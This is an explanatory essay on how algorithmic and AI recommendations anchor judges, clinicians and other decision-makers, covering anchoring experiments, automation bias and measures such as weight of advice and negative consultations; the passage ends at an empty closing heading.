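# Whether AI recommendations anchor human decision-makers, and how departures from a recommended standard are measured

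## Scores, recommendations, anchors and departures

Banks use algorithms to predict default, mental health services to predict self-harm, and courts to predict rearrest. A loan officer, therapist or judge then reads the prediction, sometimes along with a recommendation, and makes the decision. Psychologists, lawyers, doctors and economists have studied how much these predictions and recommendations change people's decisions, and whether people who go against them do so for good reason.

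After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the conditions for release before trial. The judge is supposed to set the lowest bail that will bring the person back to court and keep the public safe, and often has only minutes to decide. Suppose a man is charged with theft, and software has added two lines to his file. The first rates his risk of missing court or being arrested again as "moderate". The second recommends release without money bail, meaning he could go home without putting up any cash. The judge sets bail at $2,000 anyway.

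The judge rejected the software's recommendation but may still have been influenced by it. Without those two lines in the file, the same judge might have set bail at $10,000 instead of $2,000, in which case the advice lowered it by $8,000. A person's baseline judgement is what they decide, or would decide, without seeing the advice. The court's records will show the recommendation and the actual bail, so anyone can work out the difference between them, but the records won't show the judge's baseline judgement.

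### From a score to a binding rule

A score is an algorithm's estimate of a quantity or a risk, with no advice on what to do. A recommendation proposes an action, which the judge may adopt or refuse. People tend to call both "the algorithm", which hides a step, as Albright argues in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025). Someone has to decide how much risk is too much before a score can become a recommendation. One county might recommend release for anyone whose risk of missing court is under 20%, another for anyone under 40%. A defendant with a 30% risk would then get opposite recommendations in the two counties from the same prediction.

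Some scores are simple. The Public Safety Assessment, which more than 40 US counties use, adds up points for nine risk factors. COMPAS, another tool common in American courts, takes hundreds of inputs and has workings that outsiders cannot inspect. Either kind can come with a recommendation or without one. Albright sets out four arrangements, from the least reliance on an algorithm to the most:

1. The person decides with no information from an algorithm.
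2. The person sees a score and gets no direction about how to use it.
3. The person sees a score and a recommendation, and remains free to refuse.
4. A rule turns the algorithm's output directly into the decision.

Research showing that algorithms can beat human decision-makers compares people deciding alone with algorithms deciding alone. Where a judge still makes the final decision, the practical choice is between giving the judge only a score and adding a recommendation. In Kentucky, where bail judges already had scores, Albright estimates that adding a recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases.

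### Departures, adherence and influence

A recommendation can serve as a recommended standard, the action, value or range against which someone compares a decision. Guidelines and rules can supply a standard too. A departure is any decision that differs from it. Where the decision is a number, the departure has a size and a direction: if a guideline suggests 24 to 30 months in prison and the judge imposes 20, the departure is four months downward. Where the decision is yes or no, the only way to depart is to do the opposite, and the usual word for that is an override. The judge who asked for $2,000 overrode a recommendation against money bail. (Lawyers in the US federal courts use "departure" in a narrower, technical sense, for which "guideline departure" is the safer term.)

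The simplest statistic is the adherence rate, the share of decisions that match the recommendation. It does not measure influence, which is the change in a decision that comes from seeing the recommendation. If two judges each hear 100 cases with a recommendation to release, and each releases 80 defendants, both have an adherence rate of 80%. But the first judge might have released the same 80 people without the recommendation, while the second would have released only 50. In that case, the recommendation had no influence on the first judge and led the second to release 30 more people. A third judge who goes from 10 releases to 40 after seeing the recommendations has an adherence rate of just 40%, but was influenced as much as the second.

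### Anchoring

Advice can influence a judge by providing true information, but it can also act as an anchor. Anchoring occurs when a number someone has already seen pulls their later estimate toward it by more than the number's information justifies.

The standard illustration of anchoring is an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). The experimenters used a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 that looked fair but stopped only at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65, and paying people for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

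People can also produce their own anchors. In a study from the same paper, high school students had five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product written from 1 upward. Five seconds is enough to multiply the first few numbers and guess the rest. The median guess was 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

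These people had no particular expertise. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale tested the effect on estate agents, who walked round a real house and read a detailed booklet about it. Only the listing price varied. Agents who saw a price of $119,900 valued the house at $114,204 on average, according to EdgeProp's *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties*, and agents who saw $149,900 valued it at $128,754. The $30,000 difference in listing price raised the average valuation by $14,550, or just under half that difference. The listing price influenced business students with no experience of property about as much. A later field experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found that professional agents' valuations moved by about two-thirds of the difference in listing price. Unlike the spin of a wheel, a listing price may reflect things the seller knows about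 a house that a visitor cannot see, so an agent who gives it some weight is not obviously making a mistake.

The German sentencing experiments in Englich, Mussweiler and Strack's *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) are a cleaner test of professionals, because the number they saw carried no information. As Englich (2006) explains in *Blind or Biased?*, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read a file on a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then read a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were clearly told that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. Those who saw nine months gave higher sentences.

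The participants may not have believed the statement, so the researchers had junior lawyers generate the demand themselves by rolling loaded dice that always totaled three or nine. Those who rolled low imposed sentences of about five months on average, and those who rolled high about eight, although 79% of the participants said the demand was irrelevant to their sentence. Judges in the companion experiment shifted in the same direction, but they did not roll dice, contrary to many popular accounts. Englich adds that experienced judges were as prone to the effect as junior lawyers and more certain of their answers.

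Anchoring has held up better than most famous findings in psychology, many of which have failed to replicate. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. To test anchoring, they showed people a number that was plainly too high or too low, then asked them to estimate quantities such as the height of Mount Everest or the population of Chicago. Ten of the 13 effects replicated consistently, and anchoring came out stronger than in the original experiment, as Medical Xpress (2013) reported. Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 results and finds an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers). The effect stays large after corrections for unpublished failures.

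*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants. The anchoring effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one. A larger effect is expected without a control group, because those studies can only compare a high anchor with a low one. The pooled studies showed some signs of publication bias, and preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the anchor's relevance influence the size of the effect.

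Schley and Weingarten find smaller effects, or none, when the number is random, like the famous wheel's, when it measures a different kind of quantity, or when it is merely in view. *Evidence against subliminal anchoring* (Röseler, Schütz and colleagues, 2021) reports two failed attempts to reproduce an effect of numbers shown below the threshold of awareness. The meta-analysis in the preprint *50 Years of Anchoring* suggests that financial incentives weaken anchoring, but a pre-registered experiment with 1,968 people in the same preprint found no such difference. Unlike a random number, a risk score estimates the quantity being judged and comes from a source with some credibility. We should therefore expect it to influence people strongly, and part of that influence to be reasonable.

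Researchers still disagree about why anchors work. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction away from an anchor. Under a rival account, selective accessibility, asking whether the answer might equal the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, so a judge considering a nine-month sentence thinks first of the previous thefts. Under another, scale distortion, the anchor changes how people use the answer scale but not what they believe. Bystranowski and colleagues do not find either of these last two accounts clearly better, and suggest that each may explain some cases.

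### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means giving automated advice too little scrutiny, so that the user adopts its errors or misses what it leaves out. Unlike research on anchoring, early work on automation bias came largely from aviation, where pilots increasingly supervised autopilots and warning systems that were nearly always right.

People who rely too heavily on automated advice can make errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the user follows a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. In one experiment, pilots received a false automated alert with an instruction to shut down an engine. All of them shut it down, though they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced power to idle. In an error of omission, the user misses a problem because the system fails to flag it and the user has stopped checking. When a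 China Airlines flight lost power in one engine, the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, which hid the fault from the crew. Once the autopilot was off, the aircraft rolled to the right and descended steeply. The two types of error do not always occur together. One aviation study recorded omission errors at a rate of 55% and no commission errors, while two others found commission errors more common.

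A judge would commit the first error by accepting a "high risk" score based on another man's criminal record, even though the mix-up is clear from the file. A judge would commit the second by not asking about threats against a witness because the software, which had no field for them, showed no warning.

Automation bias and anchoring look alike because both leave the decision close to the machine's output, but they arise under different conditions. Anchoring requires a number, and the dice experiment with lawyers showed that it can occur even when the number's source is worthless, though less reliably than textbooks suggest. Automation bias requires a source that the user trusts, but the advice can be an instruction without a number, such as "shut down the engine". Telling people that the advice is random should therefore eliminate automation bias, while some anchoring may remain.

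People also err the other way through algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgement. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) reanalyses data from a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people were more willing to rely on a statistical model if they could alter its forecasts. Performance rose, largely because more of them chose the model, but their alterations did not help. Participants who could adjust each forecast by up to ten points did about as well as the model alone, and those who could rewrite ten forecasts did worse.

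### What the advice is worth

To say that someone gives advice too much or too little weight, one needs an idea of how much it deserves. The usual yardstick is Bayes' rule. A prior is what a person believes before seeing some evidence, and a posterior is the belief afterwards. The rule multiplies the prior odds by a ratio: how common the evidence is when the claim is true, divided by how common it is when the claim is false. Say a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court, which is odds of 1 to 4, and say a "high risk" score is three times as common among defendants who miss court as among those who turn up. The odds become 3 to 4, or about 43%. A judge who moves to 43% has learned something; a judge who moves to 70% has given the score more than its due. (The sum assumes that the judge's 20% did not already take in the facts behind the score, such as past arrests.)

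Worthless evidence has a likelihood ratio of one, so it should not change the prior. Tversky and Kahneman told people that a group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, then described one member, Dick, in terms that fitted both jobs equally well. The chance that Dick was an engineer was still 70%, but people said 50%, and they gave the same answer when the group had 30 engineers. The 65 on the wheel is also worthless evidence, so any movement towards it is a mistake. This is why experimenters like random anchors, and why the results do not apply directly to a score that contains real information.

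Economists care about this because an algorithm's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it will achieve in a courtroom where a person decides. Collins cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. To see how this can happen, suppose an algorithm is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a judge follows it in 80 and overrides it in 20. The adherence rate is 80% whichever cases the judge overrides, but the number of correct decisions rises to 90 if the algorithm was wrong in 15 of those 20 cases and falls to 70 if it was right in 15 of them.

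## Measuring the pull on a numerical judgement

Researchers can measure how far a number moves people's estimates by showing different numbers to different groups and comparing the answers, which gives the anchoring index. They can also ask the same person for an estimate before and after showing the number, which gives the weight of advice.

### The anchoring index

The anchoring index is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the difference between the anchors they saw:

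anchoring index = (average answer after high anchor − average answer after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers differed by as much as the anchors did. In the loaded-dice experiment, the German lawyers' average sentences differed by about 3 months and their anchors by 6, so the index is about 0.5. For Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, it is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36.

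The index depends heavily on which anchors the experimenter picks. Haag, Stingl and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Anchoring Bias*, asked people to estimate the market price of used cars from a German website. People who saw no price guessed about €9,400 on average. Those who saw the seller's listing price guessed about €10,900, and those who instead saw an advertisement for a €60,000 garage guessed about €10,400, though the effect of the advertisement only just reached statistical significance. When there is only one anchor, the group that saw none can serve as the second group, with its average guess as the second anchor. The listing prices averaged about €16,400, so their index is roughly 1,500 ÷ 7,000, or 0.21. The index for the garage is 1,000 ÷ 50,600, or 0.02. The advertisement moved people two-thirds as far in euros, but its index is about a tenth of the size because €60,000 is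 such an extreme anchor for these cars.

In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman chose anchors using a calibration group that answered each question without one. The experimenter sets the low anchor at the 15th percentile of that group's answers and the high anchor at the 85th, so both are numbers that some people would have given anyway. The experimenter can also convert each anchored answer into a percentile of the calibration group's answers, and so pool questions answered in feet with questions about populations.

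### COMPAS scores as anchors

In 2019, Vaccaro and Waldo published two experiments on whether COMPAS risk scores influence people in this way. They recruited online workers, not judges, and showed them profiles of 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The participants rated each defendant's risk and predicted whether he or she would commit another crime within two years.

The first experiment had 225 participants in three equal groups. One group saw only the profiles, another also saw the COMPAS scores, and the third saw the scores with a disclaimer that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The disclaimer was modelled on wording from the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Participants were right 54.2% of the time without the scores, 51.0% with them and 53.5% with the disclaimer added. Neither the scores nor the disclaimer made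 a statistically significant difference, even though COMPAS alone was right 65% of the time.

The scores may still have had an influence, because someone who changes ten predictions, five for the better and five for the worse, is as accurate as before.

The second experiment tested the scores' influence directly by lowering each defendant's score by three points for one group and raising it by three for the other, with limits at 0 and 10. Participants who saw the lowered scores gave an average risk rating of 3.88, compared with 5.96 for those who saw the raised ones. Both groups rated the same defendants, so the scores caused the gap. It was presumably sensible for participants to move somewhat toward the scores, since they had little reason to doubt them.

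Vaccaro and Waldo write that the low group's ratings were 42.3% lower than the high group's, a figure that needs correcting or at least some caution. The gap is 2.08 points, which is 35% of the high group's average of 5.96. The 42.3% comes from dividing by 4.92, the midpoint between the two averages.

Vaccaro and Waldo also report an average anchoring index of 56.71%. If the two groups' anchors were always six points apart, the group averages would give an index of 2.08 ÷ 6, or 35%. The limits narrow some of the gaps. For example, a defendant with a real score of 9 appears as a 6 or a 10, only four points apart. If the 40 real scores ran evenly from 1 to 10, the average gap would be 5.1 points and the index about 41%. For the averages to give 56.71%, the gap would have to average 3.7 points, which is possible only if most of the defendants had real scores of 1, 9 or 10. Vaccaro and Waldo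 calculated an index for each defendant and then averaged the 40 results, which can produce a higher number if the narrowest gaps coincided with the largest effects. I would still not rely on the 57% in comparisons with other studies, because roughly 35 to 41% fits the group averages better.

Other laboratory studies of risk scores report effects that seem smaller. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decision-making, cites a 2019 study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. This conflicts less with the larger effects than it appears to, because a large shift in ratings may change few yes-or-no answers. For example, a person can raise an estimate of someone's risk from 30% to 45% and still predict that he will stay out of trouble.

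Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, found large anchoring effects on estimates of risk, but people who saw a high anchor chose the same treatments as people who saw a low one. Studies of whether a score changes decisions therefore need to measure the decisions as well as the estimates.

### The weight of advice

The anchoring index describes groups. To measure the effect on an individual, researchers mostly use what they call the judge-advisor system, in which the "judge" is anyone making an estimate and need not have anything to do with a court. The person gives a first estimate, sees the advice, and gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person covers:

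weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, Lee, Woo and colleagues give the example of a manager who values a company at $300 million. An AI system suggests $320 million, and the manager settles on $315 million. The manager has moved $15 million of the $20 million gap towards the advice, so the weight on the advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean ignoring the AI's figure, and a weight of 1 adopting it.

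Rearranging the formula shows that the final estimate is a weighted average:

final = (1 − w) × first + w × advice

The weight people give to advice is also connected to the anchoring index. Suppose two groups have the same average first estimate, one sees advice of 30 and the other advice of 70, and everyone gives the advice weight w. The groups' final averages will differ by 40w, and dividing by the 40 points between the two pieces of advice gives an anchoring index of w. Real people don't all use the same weight, but the resemblance is one reason to study the two effects together, as Rebholz, Röseler and Groß do in *Assimilation to External Cues*.

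A weight can also be read as a measure of how much a person trusts the advice. In the model in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), w ÷ (1 − w) is how precise the person thinks the advice is, relative to their own estimate. The manager with a weight of 0.75 is therefore treating the AI as three times as precise as his or her own judgement. The weight doesn't show whether that trust is justified, because moving three-quarters of the way to a badly wrong valuation also gives a weight of 0.75.

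### Where the ratio goes wrong

If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. Researchers can drop these cases, but then they lose the ones in which the person and the algorithm already agreed.

The weight is also a problem when the first estimate is close to the advice. Someone who starts at 50, sees advice of 52 and finishes at 55 has a weight of 2.5. If they finish at 49, the weight is −0.5. In an average, these small changes can count for more than a 30-point move by someone whose first estimate was far from the algorithm's.

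A negative weight means that the person moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means that they went past it. Many researchers clip these values, setting those below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, point out that removing the negative values biases the average towards finding that people take advice. For example, if ten people ignore the advice but revise their estimates at random, five with a weight of 0.3 and five with −0.3, the true average is 0. Clipping raises it to 0.15, which makes the advice appear to have had an effect. Clipping values above 1 lowers the average. The effect of clipping is usually small, because most revised estimates fall between the first estimate and the advice.

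Lee and colleagues use a variant that can't leave the range from 0 to 1, because it measures distances and ignores their direction:

relative dependence = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The drawback is that quite different reactions can get the same score. The table shows this for someone whose first estimate is 40 and who sees advice of 60.

| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Clipped weight | Relative dependence |
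|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 55 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.75 |

A person who moves away from the advice, down to 30, scores 0.25, the same as a person who moves a little towards it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) criticise the variant for this in *Stuck on Suggestions*, although they also use it.

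### The regression version

Another approach is to skip the ratio and fit the weighted average to the data. A regression finds the coefficients that best predict the final estimate from the other two numbers:

final = a + b × first + c × advice + error

Here c is the weight on the advice, b is the weight on the person's own first estimate, and a captures any general tendency to revise upwards or downwards. The equation does not divide by the gap between the advice and the first estimate, so cases where the two agree can stay in the data and no values need clipping. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a version of it to pathologists' estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and found that the AI's figure had nearly as much weight as the pathologists' own.

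Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) recommend a mixed-effects regression, which allows for differences between individuals. It can handle several pieces of advice at once, each with its own coefficient, and they suggest using it for anchoring too.

Regression has trouble when the first estimate and the advice rise and fall together, as they will if the person and the algorithm have read the same file. Take a doctor whose first estimate is always 5 points below the algorithm's and whose final estimate is always 2 points above the first. "Final = first + 2" fits the data perfectly, and so does "final = advice − 3". In the first equation the advice has a weight of 0 and in the second it has a weight of 1. No amount of data of this kind will settle which is right. (The simple ratio gives 0.4 every time, but only because it assumes that the advice caused the whole revision.)

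Real data are less extreme, but a strong correlation still makes the separate weights unreliable. Experimenters can reduce the problem by varying the advice independently of the case, as Vaccaro and Waldo did when they shifted the COMPAS scores. Researchers working from ordinary court or hospital records usually can't vary the advice this way.

### First estimates and competing anchors

All of these before-and-after methods use the first estimate as the person's baseline judgement. But people get attached to an answer once they have given it, so the first estimate can itself become an anchor.

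Lee and colleagues asked 257 business students in South Korea to rate the creditworthiness of 30 companies each on a 20-step scale. The students made a first estimate, saw an AI system's rating, and then chose whether to accept the advice and revise. They chose to revise in about a third of cases. The further the AI's rating was from their own estimate, the more likely they were to revise, but when they did, they moved a smaller share of the distance towards it.

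A low weight of advice may mean that the person distrusts the algorithm, or just that they are reluctant to abandon a number they have already typed in. A bail judge who sees the score in the file from the start has not committed to a number, so the score could influence the judge more than the laboratory weights suggest.

Among students who had no other rating to go on, first estimates moved closer to the AI's ratings as the students worked through more companies, after allowing for differences between sessions. If they were learning to think like the AI, it had already influenced them before they saw its advice on the next company, and the weight of advice would not measure that influence.

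About half of the students also saw each company's rating from the previous year before making their first estimate. In this group, first estimates moved away from the AI's ratings with practice. These students also reduced their reliance on advice far from their first estimate more strongly than the others did, although Lee and colleagues had expected the extra rating to make them rely less on their first estimate when the AI disagreed with it.

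An extra anchor doesn't always matter, though. In the car experiments, the advertisement for a €60,000 garage had no detectable effect when people could also see the listing price. The average guess was about €11,300 with the advertisement and €11,400 without it. People seem to have ignored the irrelevant number when they had a relevant one.

Haag and colleagues also gave some participants an AI system's verdict on the listing price, shown as a traffic light. When the light was green, meaning the price was fair, people's estimates were about €1,900 closer to the listing price than those of people with no AI support. When it was red, this extra pull disappeared. An explanation of how the car's features affected its predicted value, shown without the traffic light, did not significantly change the effect of the listing price. So advice can strengthen or weaken an existing anchor, and measuring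 only the distance between the final answer and the algorithm's own number would not detect this.

### How much weight people give to advice

Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 results from 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). People therefore typically move about two-fifths of the way towards the advice, less than the half-way compromise that researchers often treat as rational. The true figure may be a little lower, since the analysis showed signs of publication bias.

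Results varied widely around the average, and nearly all of that variation was more than chance would explain. The description of the advisor mattered most. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description suggested it was poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice was good. With a neutral description, they also moved further on subjective or uncertain questions (55%) than on questions with a definite answer (35%). Age and gender made no detectable difference. Bailey and colleagues could not test the advice's actual accuracy alongside the descriptions because too few studies had recorded it.

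*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) tested whether people weigh advice differently when they think it comes from a machine. Everyone received the same advice, and only its stated source varied. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. Those told it came from an algorithm gave the estimate an average weight of 0.45, against 0.30 among those told it came from other people. The results were similar for forecasts of songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and for predictions of how attractive someone would find a potential date (0.38 against 0.26).

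Logg and colleagues clipped their weights, so the individual averages may be slightly off. The comparison between the groups is more trustworthy, because both saw the same number and had their weights calculated the same way. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, and on average the researchers wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

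This does not refute the work on algorithm aversion. In some of its best-known experiments, people had watched the algorithm make mistakes, or had to choose between its answer and their own. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. National security professionals who make forecasts regularly also gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

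### Does the pull last?

In most of these experiments, people have little chance to learn whether following the advice benefits them. Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) gave participants that chance in *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*. In their first experiment, 107 people played sellers in a market for ten rounds. In each round, three sellers set prices between 10 and 100, and the one with the lowest price earned that amount while the others earned nothing. Each seller had a reason to undercut the others, so in theory the price should fall to 10. The algorithm recommended prices averaging 55.

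Sellers gave no first estimate, so Rebholz and colleagues compared those who got advice with a control group who didn't. Sellers with individual recommendations started about 7 points above the control group's average of roughly 31, though the difference was significant only on a one-sided test. Sellers who all saw the same recommendation started no higher than the control group. Prices then fell in both advised groups, and the distance between price and advice grew by about 2 points a round. The advised sellers ended up charging less than the control group, mainly because a few people in the control group kept setting very high prices, apparently to invite the others to cooperate.

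Sellers rarely went above the algorithm's recommendation, even in the later rounds, when they seemed to be ignoring it. Sellers with individual advice did so in 3.6% of their decisions, compared with 10.8% when Rebholz and colleagues randomly reshuffled the recommendations across rounds. Sellers had come to treat the recommendation more as an upper limit than as a target, which their average distance from it would not have shown.

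The effect lasted longer in a second experiment, in which 129 people chose how much to produce over 25 rounds. Producing less raises the market price, so sellers who all hold back earn more than they would under full competition. From the second round, the algorithm calculated each seller's most profitable response to what the others had just done. For one group, it subtracted 8.25 units from that figure before giving its advice. These sellers finished with lower production and higher profits than any other group, without communicating with each other. In the price game, a seller who followed the inflated advice usually lost the round to a competitor with a lower price. Here the biased advice was profitable, so sellers had much less reason to abandon it as they gained experience.

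## Measuring the acceptance of wrong advice

The weight of advice is calculated the same way for good and bad advice, but automation bias researchers are mostly interested in what happens when the advice is wrong. Their main statistic is the number of negative consultations, cases in which a person changes a correct first judgement to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice.

### Planted errors and real errors

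To test whether people accept wrong advice, many researchers create the advice themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

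Planting errors gives researchers enough of them to count, but the result depends on which errors they pick. Few doctors will accept an absurd suggestion, but a subtle one may fool a careful doctor who would have missed the problem anyway. In a real clinic, a tool that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40 might soon lose its users' trust.

The alternative is to study a system that makes mistakes in actual use. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated readings of heart tracings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the false reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases. The harm was real, but nobody knows how the clinicians would have read the tracings on their own.

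The mammogram figures have a similar limitation. The drop from 80% to 20% is the difference between results with right advice and results with wrong advice, so it includes any help that the right suggestions gave. To count negative consultations, researchers need each person's judgement of the same case before seeing the advice.

### Eight possible outcomes

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone first, then saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources, and could keep or change their own.

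The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The table shows how the 736 decisions fell among them. (Some of the counts follow from the published ones by subtraction.)

| First answer | Advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 467 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 110 | 61 |
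| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 44 |

The 17 cases in the second row are the negative consultations. They make up 2.3% of all 736 decisions and 18% of the 92 decisions in which CORA was wrong. But a negative consultation is only possible when the doctor starts out right and the advice is wrong. This happened 48 times, and 35% of those cases became negative consultations.

A hospital deciding whether to buy CORA might want the 2.3% figure, because it shows how often the system turns a correct answer into a wrong one. But that figure would roughly halve if CORA made half as many mistakes, even if doctors were just as likely to accept each one. The 35% figure is therefore a better measure of how susceptible the doctors were to wrong advice.

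The choice of denominator can greatly change the measured rate of accepting wrong advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without an AI model's prediction, four weeks apart and in random order. The model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 aided diagnoses. In 12 of those, or 0.2% of all aided diagnoses, a pathologist who was right without the model adopted its mistake. The pathologist's answer matched the model's wrong one in 93 of the 120 diagnoses, or 77.5%.

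The 0.2% is low largely because the model was rarely wrong. The 77.5% is high because it includes 81 diagnoses that the pathologists also got wrong without the model. They were right without it in at most 39 of the 120 cases, so the share of these correct diagnoses that became wrong with the model is at least 12 out of 39, or 31%. That is close to the 35% for CORA's users.

### Counting the helpful switches

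A doctor who never changes an answer avoids negative consultations but doesn't benefit from advice, so researchers also need to count positive consultations, in which a doctor corrects a wrong answer after receiving right advice. CORA's users had 110 positive consultations, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

They would have done even better by copying CORA every time, since it was right in 87.5% of the decisions. That would have raised the number of negative consultations from 17 to 48, but also the number of corrections from 110 to 171. A low rate of negative consultations is therefore a poor goal on its own.

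*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines a "switch fraction", the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. CORA and the doctor disagreed, with one of them right, in 219 decisions. The doctors switched in 127 of these, or 58%. Doctors who switched at random 58% of the time would have the same switch fraction, but would adopt right and wrong advice at the same rate.

Chanda and colleagues avoid this by reporting two rates. When the doctors were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 64% of the time. When the doctors were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time. The doctors could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but far from perfectly.

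### The experiment with pathologists

Rosbach and colleagues counted both kinds of switch in an experiment with 28 pathology experts, just over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. The estimates came from a real AI system trained on breast cancer images from one of the study's three sources. The system was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

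An estimated percentage is rarely exactly right, so Rosbach and colleagues needed a cut-off. One method of DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, and they counted an estimate as right if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure. The experts switched to the AI's side of the cut-off in 67 of the 560 aided estimates. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38. The 38 cases in which an expert gave up a right estimate for a wrong one, called negative consultations, make up 7% of all the aided estimates.

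By this count, the AI did slightly more harm than good. But it also reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time. Both results can be true because the count doesn't reflect the size of a change. If the true figure is 30%, an expert who goes from 28% to 24% has moved only 4 points, but this counts as a negative consultation. If the true figure is 55%, an expert who goes from 80% to 60% has removed 20 points of error, but this counts as neither a positive nor a negative consultation.

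In the regression, the experts' own first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimates 0.44. The weight of the AI's estimates was 0.74 when they were closer to the truth than the experts' first estimates, and 0.30 when they were further away. The experts seem to have recognized some of the bad advice, but it still influenced them.

Half of the estimates had a ten-second countdown. The countdown raised the weight on the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48 and lowered the weight on the expert's own from 0.57 to 0.50. There were 19 negative consultations with the countdown and 19 without. Those with the countdown appeared more serious, with an average error of 28 points compared with 19 points without it, but with so few cases and such varied errors, this difference could easily be due to chance.

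More experienced experts relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues sorted them into four levels of experience, and each step up was associated with a drop of 0.06 in relative dependence, which runs from 0 to 1. An expert with over 15 years' experience would therefore score about 0.18 lower than one with under five, though the lowest group had only two participants. Relying less on the AI also means making less use of its good advice. Experts who were more confident in the estimates they made with the AI's help relied on it more.

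Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% rate is in line with a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, which found rates of 6 to 11% across several medical specialties. They take this as a sign that automation bias is fairly robust. The match may be partly coincidence, because a rate based on all decisions depends on how often each system was wrong. Calculated the same way, the lung model's rate was only 0.2%.

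They also cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that faulty decision support made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. If this is a relative increase, as such figures usually are, it would raise an error rate of 20% to about 25%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias appears to vary in size with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

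### Would the answers have changed anyway?

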